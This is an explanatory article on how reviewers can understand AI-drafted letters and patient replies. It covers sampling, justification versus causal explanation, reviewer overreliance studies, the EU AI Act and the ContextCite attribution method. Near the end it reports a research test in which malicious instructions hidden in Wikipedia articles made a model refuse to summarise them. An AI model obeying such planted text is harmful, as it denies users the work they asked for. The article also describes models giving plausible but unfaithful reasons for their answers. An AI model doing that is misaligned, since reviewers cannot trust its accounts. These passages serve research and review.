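# Explaining AI drafts to the people who review them

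## How an AI draft is made, and two meanings of "why"

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write first drafts of letters, clinical notes, messages to patients and official reports. Often a person, called the reviewer, must approve, correct or reject a draft before anyone uses it. Reviewers usually know their subject, such as housing rules or medicine, but little about how the software works.

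When a draft contains something odd, a reviewer will want to know why. Researchers and software makers offer links to sources, accounts of how the model was trained, reasons written by the model itself, and interpretations of the numbers inside it. Reviewers may not understand these explanations, and understanding them may not help in judging the draft. Much depends on what "why" means, which depends on how the text was produced.

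Suppose a city pays grants for home repairs. A resident's application is dated 3 March, the deadline was 31 March, and an inspector visited the house on 14 April. The city's software sends the file to a language model to draft the decision letter. The draft gives the inspection date, 14 April, as the application date and refuses the grant because the application was late. It leaves out the right of appeal, states the upper limit of the grant with a citation to the policy page, and closes with a long apology. A city officer now has to decide what to do with the letter.

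### From the file to the letter

The model receives the instruction, the application form, the inspection report and the policy page as one long sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers and other symbols. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model then generates text in a loop with two separate parts. A neural network, a very large mathematical function, turns the sequence so far into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the sequence and repeats the loop until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

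In symbols, if *s* is the sequence so far, the network computes a distribution *d* = *f*(*s*), where *f* contains everything specific to the model. The sampler then draws a token *t* from *d*, which is the only random step, and the next round starts from *s* followed by *t*.

Each new token joins the input for all the later ones, so the earlier parts of a draft help cause the later parts. Once "14 April" stands in the letter as the date of application, next to a deadline of 31 March, the word "late" is a reasonable continuation. If an officer asks why the letter treats the application as late, the date a line or two earlier is what needs explaining. The source of that date may even lie outside the letter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now let models generate intermediate steps before the final answer. Such a reasoning trace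 is generated in the same loop, and a wrong date there can carry over into the letter.

The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the network's huge number of internal values, called parameters. They first adjust them so that the network gives a high probability to the token that comes next in a vast body of existing text. Later they adjust them again, partly using the judgments of people who compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. People tend to like long and detailed answers, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, expect this preference to affect the form of what models write. It may partly explain the long apology.

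### Why it is right, and why it is there

The officer can mean two things by asking why the draft refuses the grant. The officer may want to know whether the refusal is right, given the rules and the facts. That calls for a justification, which gives grounds for thinking that a statement is right, whatever led the model to write it. The officer may also want to know what made the model write this text and not another, which calls for a causal explanation.

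Philosophers make the same distinction about human actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) gives the example of Galahad, who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag. He hates Paraguayans, and an acquaintance who wanted to make his hatred harmless has convinced him of the superstition that this will destroy them. His hatred and the superstition explain why he does it but don't justify it.

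Chatbots make the two meanings of "why" easy to confuse, because they attach supporting detail to nearly every answer, and that detail looks like a report of how the answer arose. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean reasons why an answer is correct, and they don't assume that those reasons describe how the model got there. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction for sources, separating corroborative attribution, which links a statement to a source that supports it, from contributive attribution, which links it to the source that caused the model to write it.

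A sentence in the grant letter can be justified and still have a bad cause. Suppose the figure for the upper limit is correct and the policy page confirms it, so the officer has a justification. Suppose also that the model would have written the same figure without the policy page, because the figure appears often in old council documents in its training text. That cause does no harm in this letter, but once the city raises the limit, the model may keep writing the old figure and citing the new policy page beside it.

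The refusal is the opposite case. "The model used the inspection date as the application date" may be an exactly correct report of what happened, but the sentence it explains is still false. This explanation helps the officer only because it names a date that anyone can look up in the file. An equally correct explanation in terms of the network's internal numbers would give the officer nothing to look up.

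Roughly, then, the officer needs justification to decide whether this letter can go out, and causes to guess what the software will do with the next file. The rest of the letter fits this distinction less neatly. The letter leaves out the right of appeal, and an omission contains no statement to justify or source. The apology is neither true nor false, but the officer can still reasonably ask whether it suits a public authority, though this stretches the word "justification".

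### Faithful and plausible

A causal explanation can be wrong and still convince people. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, and plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. For example, "The city applies its deadlines strictly so that all applicants get equal treatment" is a plausible explanation of the refusal, but it is not faithful if the model mixed up two dates.

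Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the gap by asking a model whether the football sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. With "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B, the model answered B and explained that throw-ins are common and a skilled player could well take one. With the options swapped, it answered B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws. Both reasons read smoothly, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed. The example is weak evidence, though, because the sampler draws at random and a single pair of runs cannot rule out that the model changed its judgment by chance.

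Nobody can check faithfulness directly because there is no independent record of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Researchers rely on proxies, such as changing the input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating these proxies as an open problem, because they rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

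*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that much of the literature uses "faithful" in another sense, to describe text that sticks to what the user supplied. In that sense the grant letter itself is unfaithful, because it garbles a date from the file. It is simpler to call the garbled date an error and keep "faithful" for explanations.

### Rather than what?

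Any event has more causes than people want to hear about. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. For a car crash, that history includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. The causal history of the grant letter likewise includes the inspector's visit, the layout of the application form and a vast amount of other people's writing.

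People narrow this down by asking why one thing happened rather than another. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped cause the visit, but it would equally have helped cause a visit to Oxford, so it does not explain why he went to Melbourne instead.

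Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls the alternative the foil and points out that a different foil can require a different answer. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while a lack of food reserves may explain why India rather than some other country had one. The same applies to the wrong date in the letter. The letter may contain 14 April rather than no date at all because the instruction asks for the date of application. But the instruction doesn't explain why the letter contains 14 April rather than 3 March, since it would have led to a date either way. A better answer might be that the inspection report came last in the file, or that its date stood under the heading "Date".

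Lewis and Lipton disagree about what makes a good answer to such a question, and their disagreement bears directly on the letter. Lewis thinks it is enough to name a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative. Lipton replies with a variant of the Melbourne story in which Oxford has also sent an invitation. The Monash invitation still passes Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it no longer explains the choice. Lipton instead requires a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the alternative.

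The explanation "the letter contains 14 April because 14 April was in the file" passes Lewis's test, but 3 March was in the file as well. Software that highlights the inspection report as the source of the date gives the same kind of explanation. It shows the officer where the wrong date came from, but not why the letter doesn't use the right one. Lipton's test is more useful here, although he admits that it doesn't settle what counts as a counterpart or what to do when there are several differences.

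Contrasts also make it possible to ask about omissions. "Why is there no right of appeal?" is hard to investigate. If the officer instead asks "Why is it missing here, when last week's refusal had it?", they can compare the two files. If last week's instruction mentioned appeals and this week's did not, that difference is a plausible explanation, and someone can test it by adding the sentence about appeals to this week's instruction and running the model again.

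The same idea works for single words. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, ask why a model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", and then why "barking" instead of "walking". Methods that explain only why the model predicted "barking" usually give the most weight to the word immediately before it. Contrastive methods identify more specific influences.

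### When the answer is luck

Some contrastive questions have no answer except chance. Suppose the apology so far reads "We feel", and the network gives "regret" a probability of 0.55, "sorry" 0.40, and other words the remaining 0.05. (Treat each word as one token.) The sampler draws "regret", and a reviewer asks why the draft says "regret" rather than "sorry". Only the random draw explains the difference, because the instruction, the file, the training and every number inside the network would have been exactly the same if "sorry" had come up.

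Lewis took this view of chance events in general. He held that we can explain a chance event by describing its causal history, but never why it happened rather than the alternative, whatever the probabilities were. Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, is less strict. On his account, a cause can explain why one outcome occurred rather than another, but only if it made that outcome the more probable of the two. A coin's heavy bias towards heads can explain why it landed heads rather than tails, but not the reverse. "Regret" had a probability of 0.55 and "sorry" 0.40, so the file and the instruction could explain why "regret" came up rather than "sorry", but could not have explained the opposite result.

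Sober suggests the difference between the two probabilities as a natural measure of explanatory power, but warns that a single number may not capture it. Here the difference is 0.15, on a scale where a deterministic cause scores 1. In a case this close, an officer who says "it was luck" leaves out very little. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.005, that answer would be silly, and Sober's account would look better than Lewis's.

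The probabilities themselves have an explanation, and the sampler design that Chatzi and colleagues use separates them from the random part of the choice. The sampler takes the logarithm of each word's probability, adds a fresh random number to it, and picks the word with the highest total. The logarithms of 0.55 and 0.40 are about 0.32 apart, so "regret" starts with a lead of 0.32, and "sorry" overtakes it whenever its random number exceeds the one for "regret" by more than that. The random numbers have nothing to do with grants or apologies, but a formal instruction, or the stiff tone of official letters in the training text, may have contributed to the lead.

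*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) presents a method for dividing such a lead among the tokens of the input. For each token, it estimates the contribution to the chosen word's score and subtracts the contribution to the foil's score. The results show which parts of the input pushed towards "regret" and which towards "sorry". The experiments used GPT-2 and other models of at most about 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

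Whoever runs the model can reduce the role of the random draw. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even or more lopsided. Another, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely words, in order, until their combined probability passes a threshold, and drops the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, "regret" and "sorry" are the only words kept, because together they make 0.95, and their probabilities become about 0.58 and 0.42. The question "Why 'regret' rather than 'apologetic'?" then has a good answer, which is that the sampler had excluded "apologetic".

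In practice, some randomness remains even at temperature zero, where the sampler always takes the most probable word. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He ran one model 1,000 times at temperature zero on the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

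The texts differed because the load on the server varied. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the machine adds certain numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits, which is presumably enough to change the choice between two nearly tied words. After He changed the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. So "why 'Queens' rather than 'New York City'?" has a causal answer here, which is how many other people were using the server at that moment, but that answer is of no use to a reviewer.

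Chance also makes it hard to find the cause of an error by changing the file and running the model again. Suppose the officer has someone remove the inspection report, and the new letter treats the application as being on time. The report may have caused the error, or the second run may have avoided it by chance. Chatzi and colleagues show the difficulty with a model that gives its favourite colour as blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue, the rest of the reply may come out quite differently, but this may also happen if "blue" stays and the model runs again.

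Their remedy is to store the state of the random number generator at each step and reuse it, so that only the deliberate change can make a difference. The reply is then that purple is the colour of lavender. However, different sampler designs can produce identical probabilities but different results for what would have happened after a change, so the answer holds only for the design in use. A cruder method is to run both versions of the file many times and count the letters with the wrong date.

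### Three places to look for causes

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) group methods for tracing a model's behaviour by whether they trace it to the input, the training data, or the network's internal components. Separate research communities developed these methods, with separate vocabularies, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the techniques are largely the same. The simplest technique is to change something and see what happens to the output.

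Applied to the input, this means deleting the inspection report and running the model again, which takes very little compute. Applied to the training data, it means retraining the whole model without a document, once for every document under suspicion. This is too expensive for a large model, so researchers use approximations. Applied to the inside of the network, it means altering a component while the model runs and checking whether the output changes from "14 April" to "3 March".

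The wrong date has causes in all three places. It came from the file, through a computation inside the network, and training had set the parameters for that computation. How much each place helps explain the draft depends on the question. The file is a sensible place to start for the date, but it probably holds little about the apology, which the training is more likely to explain. The officer can open the file and compare two dates, but has no access to the training data and would need someone to interpret the activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text.

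## What a reviewer needs to know to judge a draft

Reviewers often miss errors like the wrong date in the grant letter, even though they are easy to check. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where language models draft replies to the questions patients send their clinic through a website called a patient portal.

### Reviewing with only the draft and the message

In a 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Joshua Biro and colleagues reported a simulation with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. The physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft of the reply, and could edit every draft before sending it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs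 of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Accepting an incorrect AI output is called overreliance, and these physicians had little sense that they were doing it. In a survey afterwards, 90% rated the drafts as trustworthy and 75% as safe to use.

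Medical Economics also reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited the draft without fixing the error. A record of edits is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer checked the draft.

The simulation was small, and these figures don't show how many physicians would have missed the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, more accurate software could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

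The physicians very likely had the medical knowledge they needed. The child's symptoms were in the message, and a primary care physician who stopped to think about them would probably have considered diabetes. But the draft already attributed the symptoms to a stomach bug, and most of the physicians didn't reconsider the cause. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) say that to cope with AI errors, people must be able to notice when the AI has made a choice that matters and have enough context to judge it. In legal documents the choice may be as small as "will" instead of "shall". The officer has all the context needed to judge "14 April", but may never notice that the AI made a choice there.

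### What drafts tend to get wrong

A reviewer who knows the usual faults of drafts can look for them. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth collected 146,000 patient messages from a large American hospital system, along with clinicians' replies. They used most of this material to train models. To compare drafts with clinicians' replies, they used three smaller sets of 100 to 300 messages each and had a language model sort the sentences by purpose.

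| Replies that contain | Written by clinicians | Drafted by unadapted models |
|---|---|---|
| a question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| a question about medication | 30% | 5% |
| a medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| a plan for treatment or tests | 19% | 82% |

The gap may be smaller elsewhere. In two of the three sets, the clinicians were paid to write ideal replies and had a list of recommended themes, which included asking questions. The models behind these percentages were also small, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and much stronger ones now exist.

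A missing question is hard for a reviewer to notice because the draft has a fluent answer in its place. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Every statement in the draft could have been true, and links to sources would not have revealed the missing question because they attach only to what the draft says.

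Not every edit corrects an error. Seegmiller and colleagues also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages, and measured how useful one clinician's reply would be as a draft for another. Their score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of the draft that the second clinician could keep with the share of the second clinician's reply that the draft already covered. Clinicians scored 0.24 against each other, and the best model scored 0.26. The clinicians hardly agreed on whether to include a plan in case the symptoms got worse (0.06). Some thought such plans burden patients more than they help. A reviewer who deletes one may be expressing a preference, and no explanation of the draft could show that the deletion was right or wrong.

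### Good drafts still need checking

Better drafts still need review, because the reviewer can't know in advance that a draft is good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were keeping to their treatment. The software placed each section beside a chart of the relevant data, so a physician could compare a sentence about blood pressure with the readings. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the text and found no safety-critical problems. They rated the drafts 4.86 on average on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant equal to the reports they normally wrote by hand.

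They rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on the same scale, which means no saving. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox" because the physicians remain responsible for the report and so have to check all of it, however accurate the drafts are.

The paradox is believable, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Its results on time are ratings, not measurements, and the three physicians' averages ranged from 4.00 to 5.38. The paper calls the charts effective based on a rating of 5.08 for ease of finding information, which is barely above the score for no change. No one put known errors into the reports, so "no safety-critical problems" means only that the physicians noticed none. The physicians in Biro's simulation also thought well of their drafts.

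AI drafts have not consistently saved clinicians time in studies that measured it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 10,679 replies in which physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and wrote longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. An explanation that made checking quicker would therefore be useful.

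### Fok and Weld's argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can improve a decision only by making the AI's output easier to check. The paper considers a person deciding a single case with a recommendation from an AI and perhaps an explanation of it. The aim is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, for example by being more accurate or quicker.

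For that, the person must judge whether this particular output is right. People who accept everything do exactly as well as the AI, and people who ignore it do as well as they would have done anyway. Fok and Weld illustrate the gain from telling right outputs from wrong ones with an AI that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Avery, working alone, is right 80% of the time. If the explanations always let Avery see whether the AI is right, Avery can keep its correct answers and work out the rest alone. The expected accuracy is

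0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82,

which is slightly better than Avery's own 0.80.

The result depends heavily on how well Avery can recognise wrong answers. If Avery recognises only a third of them, roughly the rate in Biro's simulation, and accepts everything else, accuracy falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.34. Avery would be far more accurate with the AI switched off.

Fok and Weld use a maze to show how an explanation can help a person check an AI's answer. Asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, the AI could answer only "yes", and the person would have to solve the maze to check it. If the AI also draws the path, the person can just follow the line. Drawing 90% of the path would probably still save effort. A drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

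A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI names the one with the shortest route. A drawing of that route doesn't show that the other two are longer, so the person would need to see the shortest route to each exit. In the grant letter, the officer can check the date of application with a link to the application form. But if the letter stated that no exception to the deadline applied, the officer would need to see all the exceptions, not just one that didn't fit the case.

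Fok and Weld claim that most explanations do not help with checking. The usual kind highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the output, which helps only if the highlighted passage settles the question. In one of their examples, an AI wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, so the reader has to go through the whole text anyway. Highlighting works well when the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the highlighted words come from a trusted article.

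As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 experiments with explanations. In the five where they judge that the explanation made checking possible, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three the pair did, but it also did so when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations made checking possible, and the results of the experiments were already known. Other people might have sorted the explanations differently.

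Lastly, many tasks give the reviewer no easy way to check the answer. A reviewer can't tell from a court file whether a defendant will commit another crime. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from psychology between intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and judgmental tasks, which do not. A letter usually involves both. The date of application is intellective, but the length of the apology is judgmental, and so is the backup plan that the Dartmouth clinicians disagreed about.

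For a single decision, whether a reviewer can use the explanation to check the answer matters more than whether it accurately describes how the AI reached that answer. People often solve a problem by intuition and construct the argument for their solution afterwards. The argument isn't how they reached the solution, but others can still use it to check the result.

### Judging the reviewer

The argument also affects what counts as good reviewing. Fok and Weld think it is a bad standard to judge people's reliance on an AI by whether they accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers often call reliance that meets this standard appropriate, while Fok and Weld call it outcome-graded. In their example, an AI gives a bank the same advice on two loan applications with identical details. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, the bank was right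 to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart.

The standard also doesn't measure how well people do after they reject an output. Avery and Blake can use the picture-sorting AI equally carefully, and both score almost perfectly on outcome-graded reliance. But Blake is right only 50% of the time alone and reaches only 55% accuracy with the AI.

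Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which treats a person's reliance as appropriate if they accept the AI's output when the AI can be expected to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. An experienced photographer relies on a camera's automatic exposure most of the time but overrides it in snow, where it often goes wrong. This is a good strategy even if the automatic setting would have worked on a particular snowy day.

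This seems the fairer way to judge someone who predicts loan defaults, but it is less convincing for the grant letter. The correct date was in the file, so it isn't unfair to blame the officer for missing it. Both standards also leave out the option of checking part of a draft before accepting or rejecting it. Even an officer who expects the software to be right 99% of the time can and should spend ten seconds checking the one date that decides the case.

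### Where causes help

Fok and Weld restrict their claim to single decisions. The misread date looks like a counterexample even to that limited claim, because an officer who learns that the date comes from the inspection report will see at once that something is wrong.

They could reply that the explanation helps because it makes the date easier to check. They accept that an explanation sometimes exposes a fatal flaw, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a spot outside the lung. They expect this to be rare, because a wrong output often has a credible explanation. For instance, the application form might show both the date the applicant signed it and the date the city received it, and the model might have taken the wrong one. "The date comes from the application form" would then reassure the officer and hide the error.

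Fok and Weld add that a person who spots a flawed explanation still has to solve the problem from scratch, and may reject a correct answer because its explanation was flawed. This matters less for drafts than for yes-or-no answers. Once the officer knows the date is wrong, the right one is easy to find. The paragraph about the upper limit of the grant can stay, but the refusal has to be removed because it depended on the date.

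A more serious difficulty in applying the argument to drafts is that reviewers do more than decide single cases. They, or colleagues they report problems to, also change the model's instructions. When Seegmiller and colleagues added a short description of eight themes of a good reply to the instructions, the share of drafts with a question about symptoms rose from 2% to 26%. The change did not reduce the surplus of medical assessments, which rose from 89% to 94% of drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a large health system in New York and found that their use of drafts rose from 12% to 20% with refined instructions. That study was observational, so other changes over the same months may have contributed.

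To improve instructions, people need to know what caused the draft to come out as it did, but this causal knowledge can be simple. Seegmiller and colleagues got it by changing the instructions and counting the effects on the drafts, without needing to look inside the model. An officer without access to the instructions can still write "the dates go wrong when the file contains an inspection report", which is far more useful to whoever maintains the software than "the date was wrong".

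Knowing what caused a draft also helps a reviewer decide how far to trust the next one. Fok and Weld concede that faithful explanations may give people a better picture of an AI's abilities over time, and their own strategy-graded standard relies on such a picture, since the photographer has to know about snow. The officer could learn about inspection reports from a record of past errors, without any explanation. A causal explanation would help when the record gives no guidance, for example when the city introduces a new form with two dates on it. For this purpose, the explanation does have to be faithful. If the officer wrongly believed that the software had refused the grant because the city applies its deadlines strictly, they would watch for the wrong thing in the next file.

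Finally, the reviewer has to answer for the decision. If the resident asks why the city refused the grant, the officer must give the rule and the facts, not an account of how the model arrived at "late". An officer who can't justify the refusal without the software shouldn't send it. Fok and Weld's emphasis on checking seems right here. But if a wrong letter goes out, the resident or the officer's manager may well ask how it happened, and then the cause matters again.

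### Which explanation for which decision

The table applies this to the grant letter. The officer can make the first three decisions alone, but the last two may be up to a manager or the people who run the software.

| Decision | What the person needs to find out | Explanation that helps | In the grant letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the draft | Whether its statements are right and nothing required is missing | Justification: the passages in the file and the policy that support each statement, and a list of what a refusal must contain | The form gives 3 March and the right of appeal is missing, so the letter can't go out |
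| Correct it | What should replace the faulty passage, and what else depends on it | Justification for the new wording; the source of the error can point to related mistakes | Replace 14 April with 3 March, then reconsider the refusal that followed from it |
| Reject it | Whether so much is wrong that a new letter is quicker | Justification for the main decision | The application was on time, so the officer sets the refusal aside and assesses the grant again |
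| Change the instructions | What in the instructions or the file led to the fault, and whether a change removes it | Causal explanation, tested on repeated drafts because single drafts vary by chance | Ask for the date on the application form and a paragraph on appeals, then compare several new drafts with old ones |
| Stop using the tool | How often serious errors get past reviewers, and whether anyone can prevent them | A record of errors over many letters, with a causal explanation of why they recur | Wrong dates keep appearing after the change, and officers keep missing them |

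### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to supply such a system in a way that enables overseers to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't prescribe a particular kind of explanation or mention explaining what caused an output.

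The grant software may or may not be high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits, or to grant or withdraw them. Recital 58 counts housing assistance as one of these benefits, so a grant for home repairs could qualify. The classification would then depend largely on what the city intends the software to do. If an officer decides each case and the software only words the decision, the city could argue that the software doesn't evaluate eligibility. But in the example, the draft itself contains the finding that the application was late. The European Commission's examples of systems outside this category include software that only suggests and pre-fills applications for support, or that only directs an application to the right office. These examples accompany the Commission's *Guidelines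 on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which were still a draft during the public consultation that ended on 23 July 2026.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

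## Tracing a statement to the documents the model was given

Software that drafts from a file can link each statement to a passage in the file. The link may show that the passage supports the statement (corroborative attribution) or that the passage was a cause of it (contributive attribution). Worledge and colleagues define both using a scoring rule *v*, which takes a statement *z* and a source *s* and returns a number. The source counts as an attribution for the statement if *v*(*z*, *s*) reaches a chosen threshold. The number measures how far the source implies the statement in corroborative attribution, and how much the output depended on the source in contributive attribution.

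When a model copies a fact correctly, both rules usually identify the same passage. They give different results when the model misreads the file or doesn't need it.

| Statement in the grant letter | Source that supports it | Source that caused it |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline was 31 March | The policy page | The policy page |
| The application was received on 14 April | None | The inspection report |
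| The upper limit of the grant | The policy page | None in the file, if the model would have written the figure anyway |

A corroborative method that works correctly finds nothing for the wrong date, which warns the officer that something is wrong but doesn't show what happened. A contributive method finds the inspection report. It finds nothing in the file for the upper limit, and tracing that figure to the training text takes other methods.

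### How ContextCite works

An obvious way to find the cause of the date is to remove a document and run the model again, but the new letter may differ by chance. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, avoid this problem by not generating a new letter. Their method keeps the original letter and calculates how probable its wording would have been with parts of the file missing:

1. Split the documents into sources. These are usually sentences, but they can also be paragraphs or whole documents.
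2. Choose a statement in the letter, such as "received on 14 April".
3. Keep each source with a probability of one half and delete the rest. Write the result as a list *v* of ones (kept) and zeros (deleted).
4. Run the network on the shortened file and the original letter. Record *f*(*v*), the probability of the statement given the letter up to that point.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random deletions, between 32 and 256 times in the experiments.
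6. Fit a linear model to the results and read its weights as scores.

The linear model predicts the logarithm of the odds, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1 and a straight line can. With *d* sources, it is

ln[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d *v*_d.

Each weight estimates how much the log-odds of the statement rise when the file contains that source. A standard technique called LASSO chooses *b* and the weights to minimise

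(1/2*n*) × (sum of squared prediction errors) + *λ* × (|*w*₁| + … + |*w*_d|),

where *n* is the number of runs and *λ* is a small constant. The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to analyse a text of 98 sentences, and two of the sentences were mainly responsible.

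We can apply this to the grant letter by treating each document as one source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "received on 14 April" has a probability of 0.90 with the full file, 0.05 without the inspection report, and 0.89 without the application form. Removing the inspection report then lowers the log-odds by 5.14, from 2.20 to −2.94, while removing the application form lowers them by only 0.11. If the effects are additive, the inspection report scores about 5.1 and the application form about 0.1.

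The application form's score is near zero, which suggests that the form played almost no part in the choice of date. If 3 March had been a likely alternative, removing the form would have made 14 April more probable, and the form's score would have been negative.

The officer can open the inspection report and see that it gives 14 April as the date of the visit. If a source caused a statement but does not support it, the statement may be wrong, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues show that software can check for this. They gave a model only the highest-scoring sources for its own answer and asked it whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two collections, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than giving the model all the documents again.

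The method can also find causes that nobody suspected. In one test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in Wikipedia articles to make a model refuse to summarise them. For an article about Tupper Lake in New York, ContextCite gave the highest score to a different sentence, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the hidden instructions.

### What it costs and what it misses

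Every deletion requires another run of the network, but one run gives the probability of every word in the letter, so it can be used for all the letter's statements. Deleting sentences one at a time would often take longer, because each sentence would need its own run. The Wikipedia articles in one test collection averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872. ContextCite also requires access to the model's probabilities, which an officer using finished software is unlikely to have.

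The evidence that the scores identify real causes is fairly good. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered a statement's probability more than deleting those picked by methods that need less computation, such as choosing the sentences most similar to the statement. Most of these tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a smaller test used one with 70 billion. Scores for single words were less accurate than scores for sentences, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

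A linear model assumes that the effects of the sources add up, which can fail when documents in the file repeat the same information. Suppose an email in the file also gives 14 April under the heading "Date", and that either document alone keeps the probability at 0.90, while removing both lowers it to 0.05. Someone who removed one document at a time would see no change and might conclude that neither mattered. ContextCite does better because some of its random deletions remove both, and it gives each a score of about 2.6. But its linear model also predicts that removing just one would lower the probability from 0.97 to 0.71, when in fact it would stay at 0.90.

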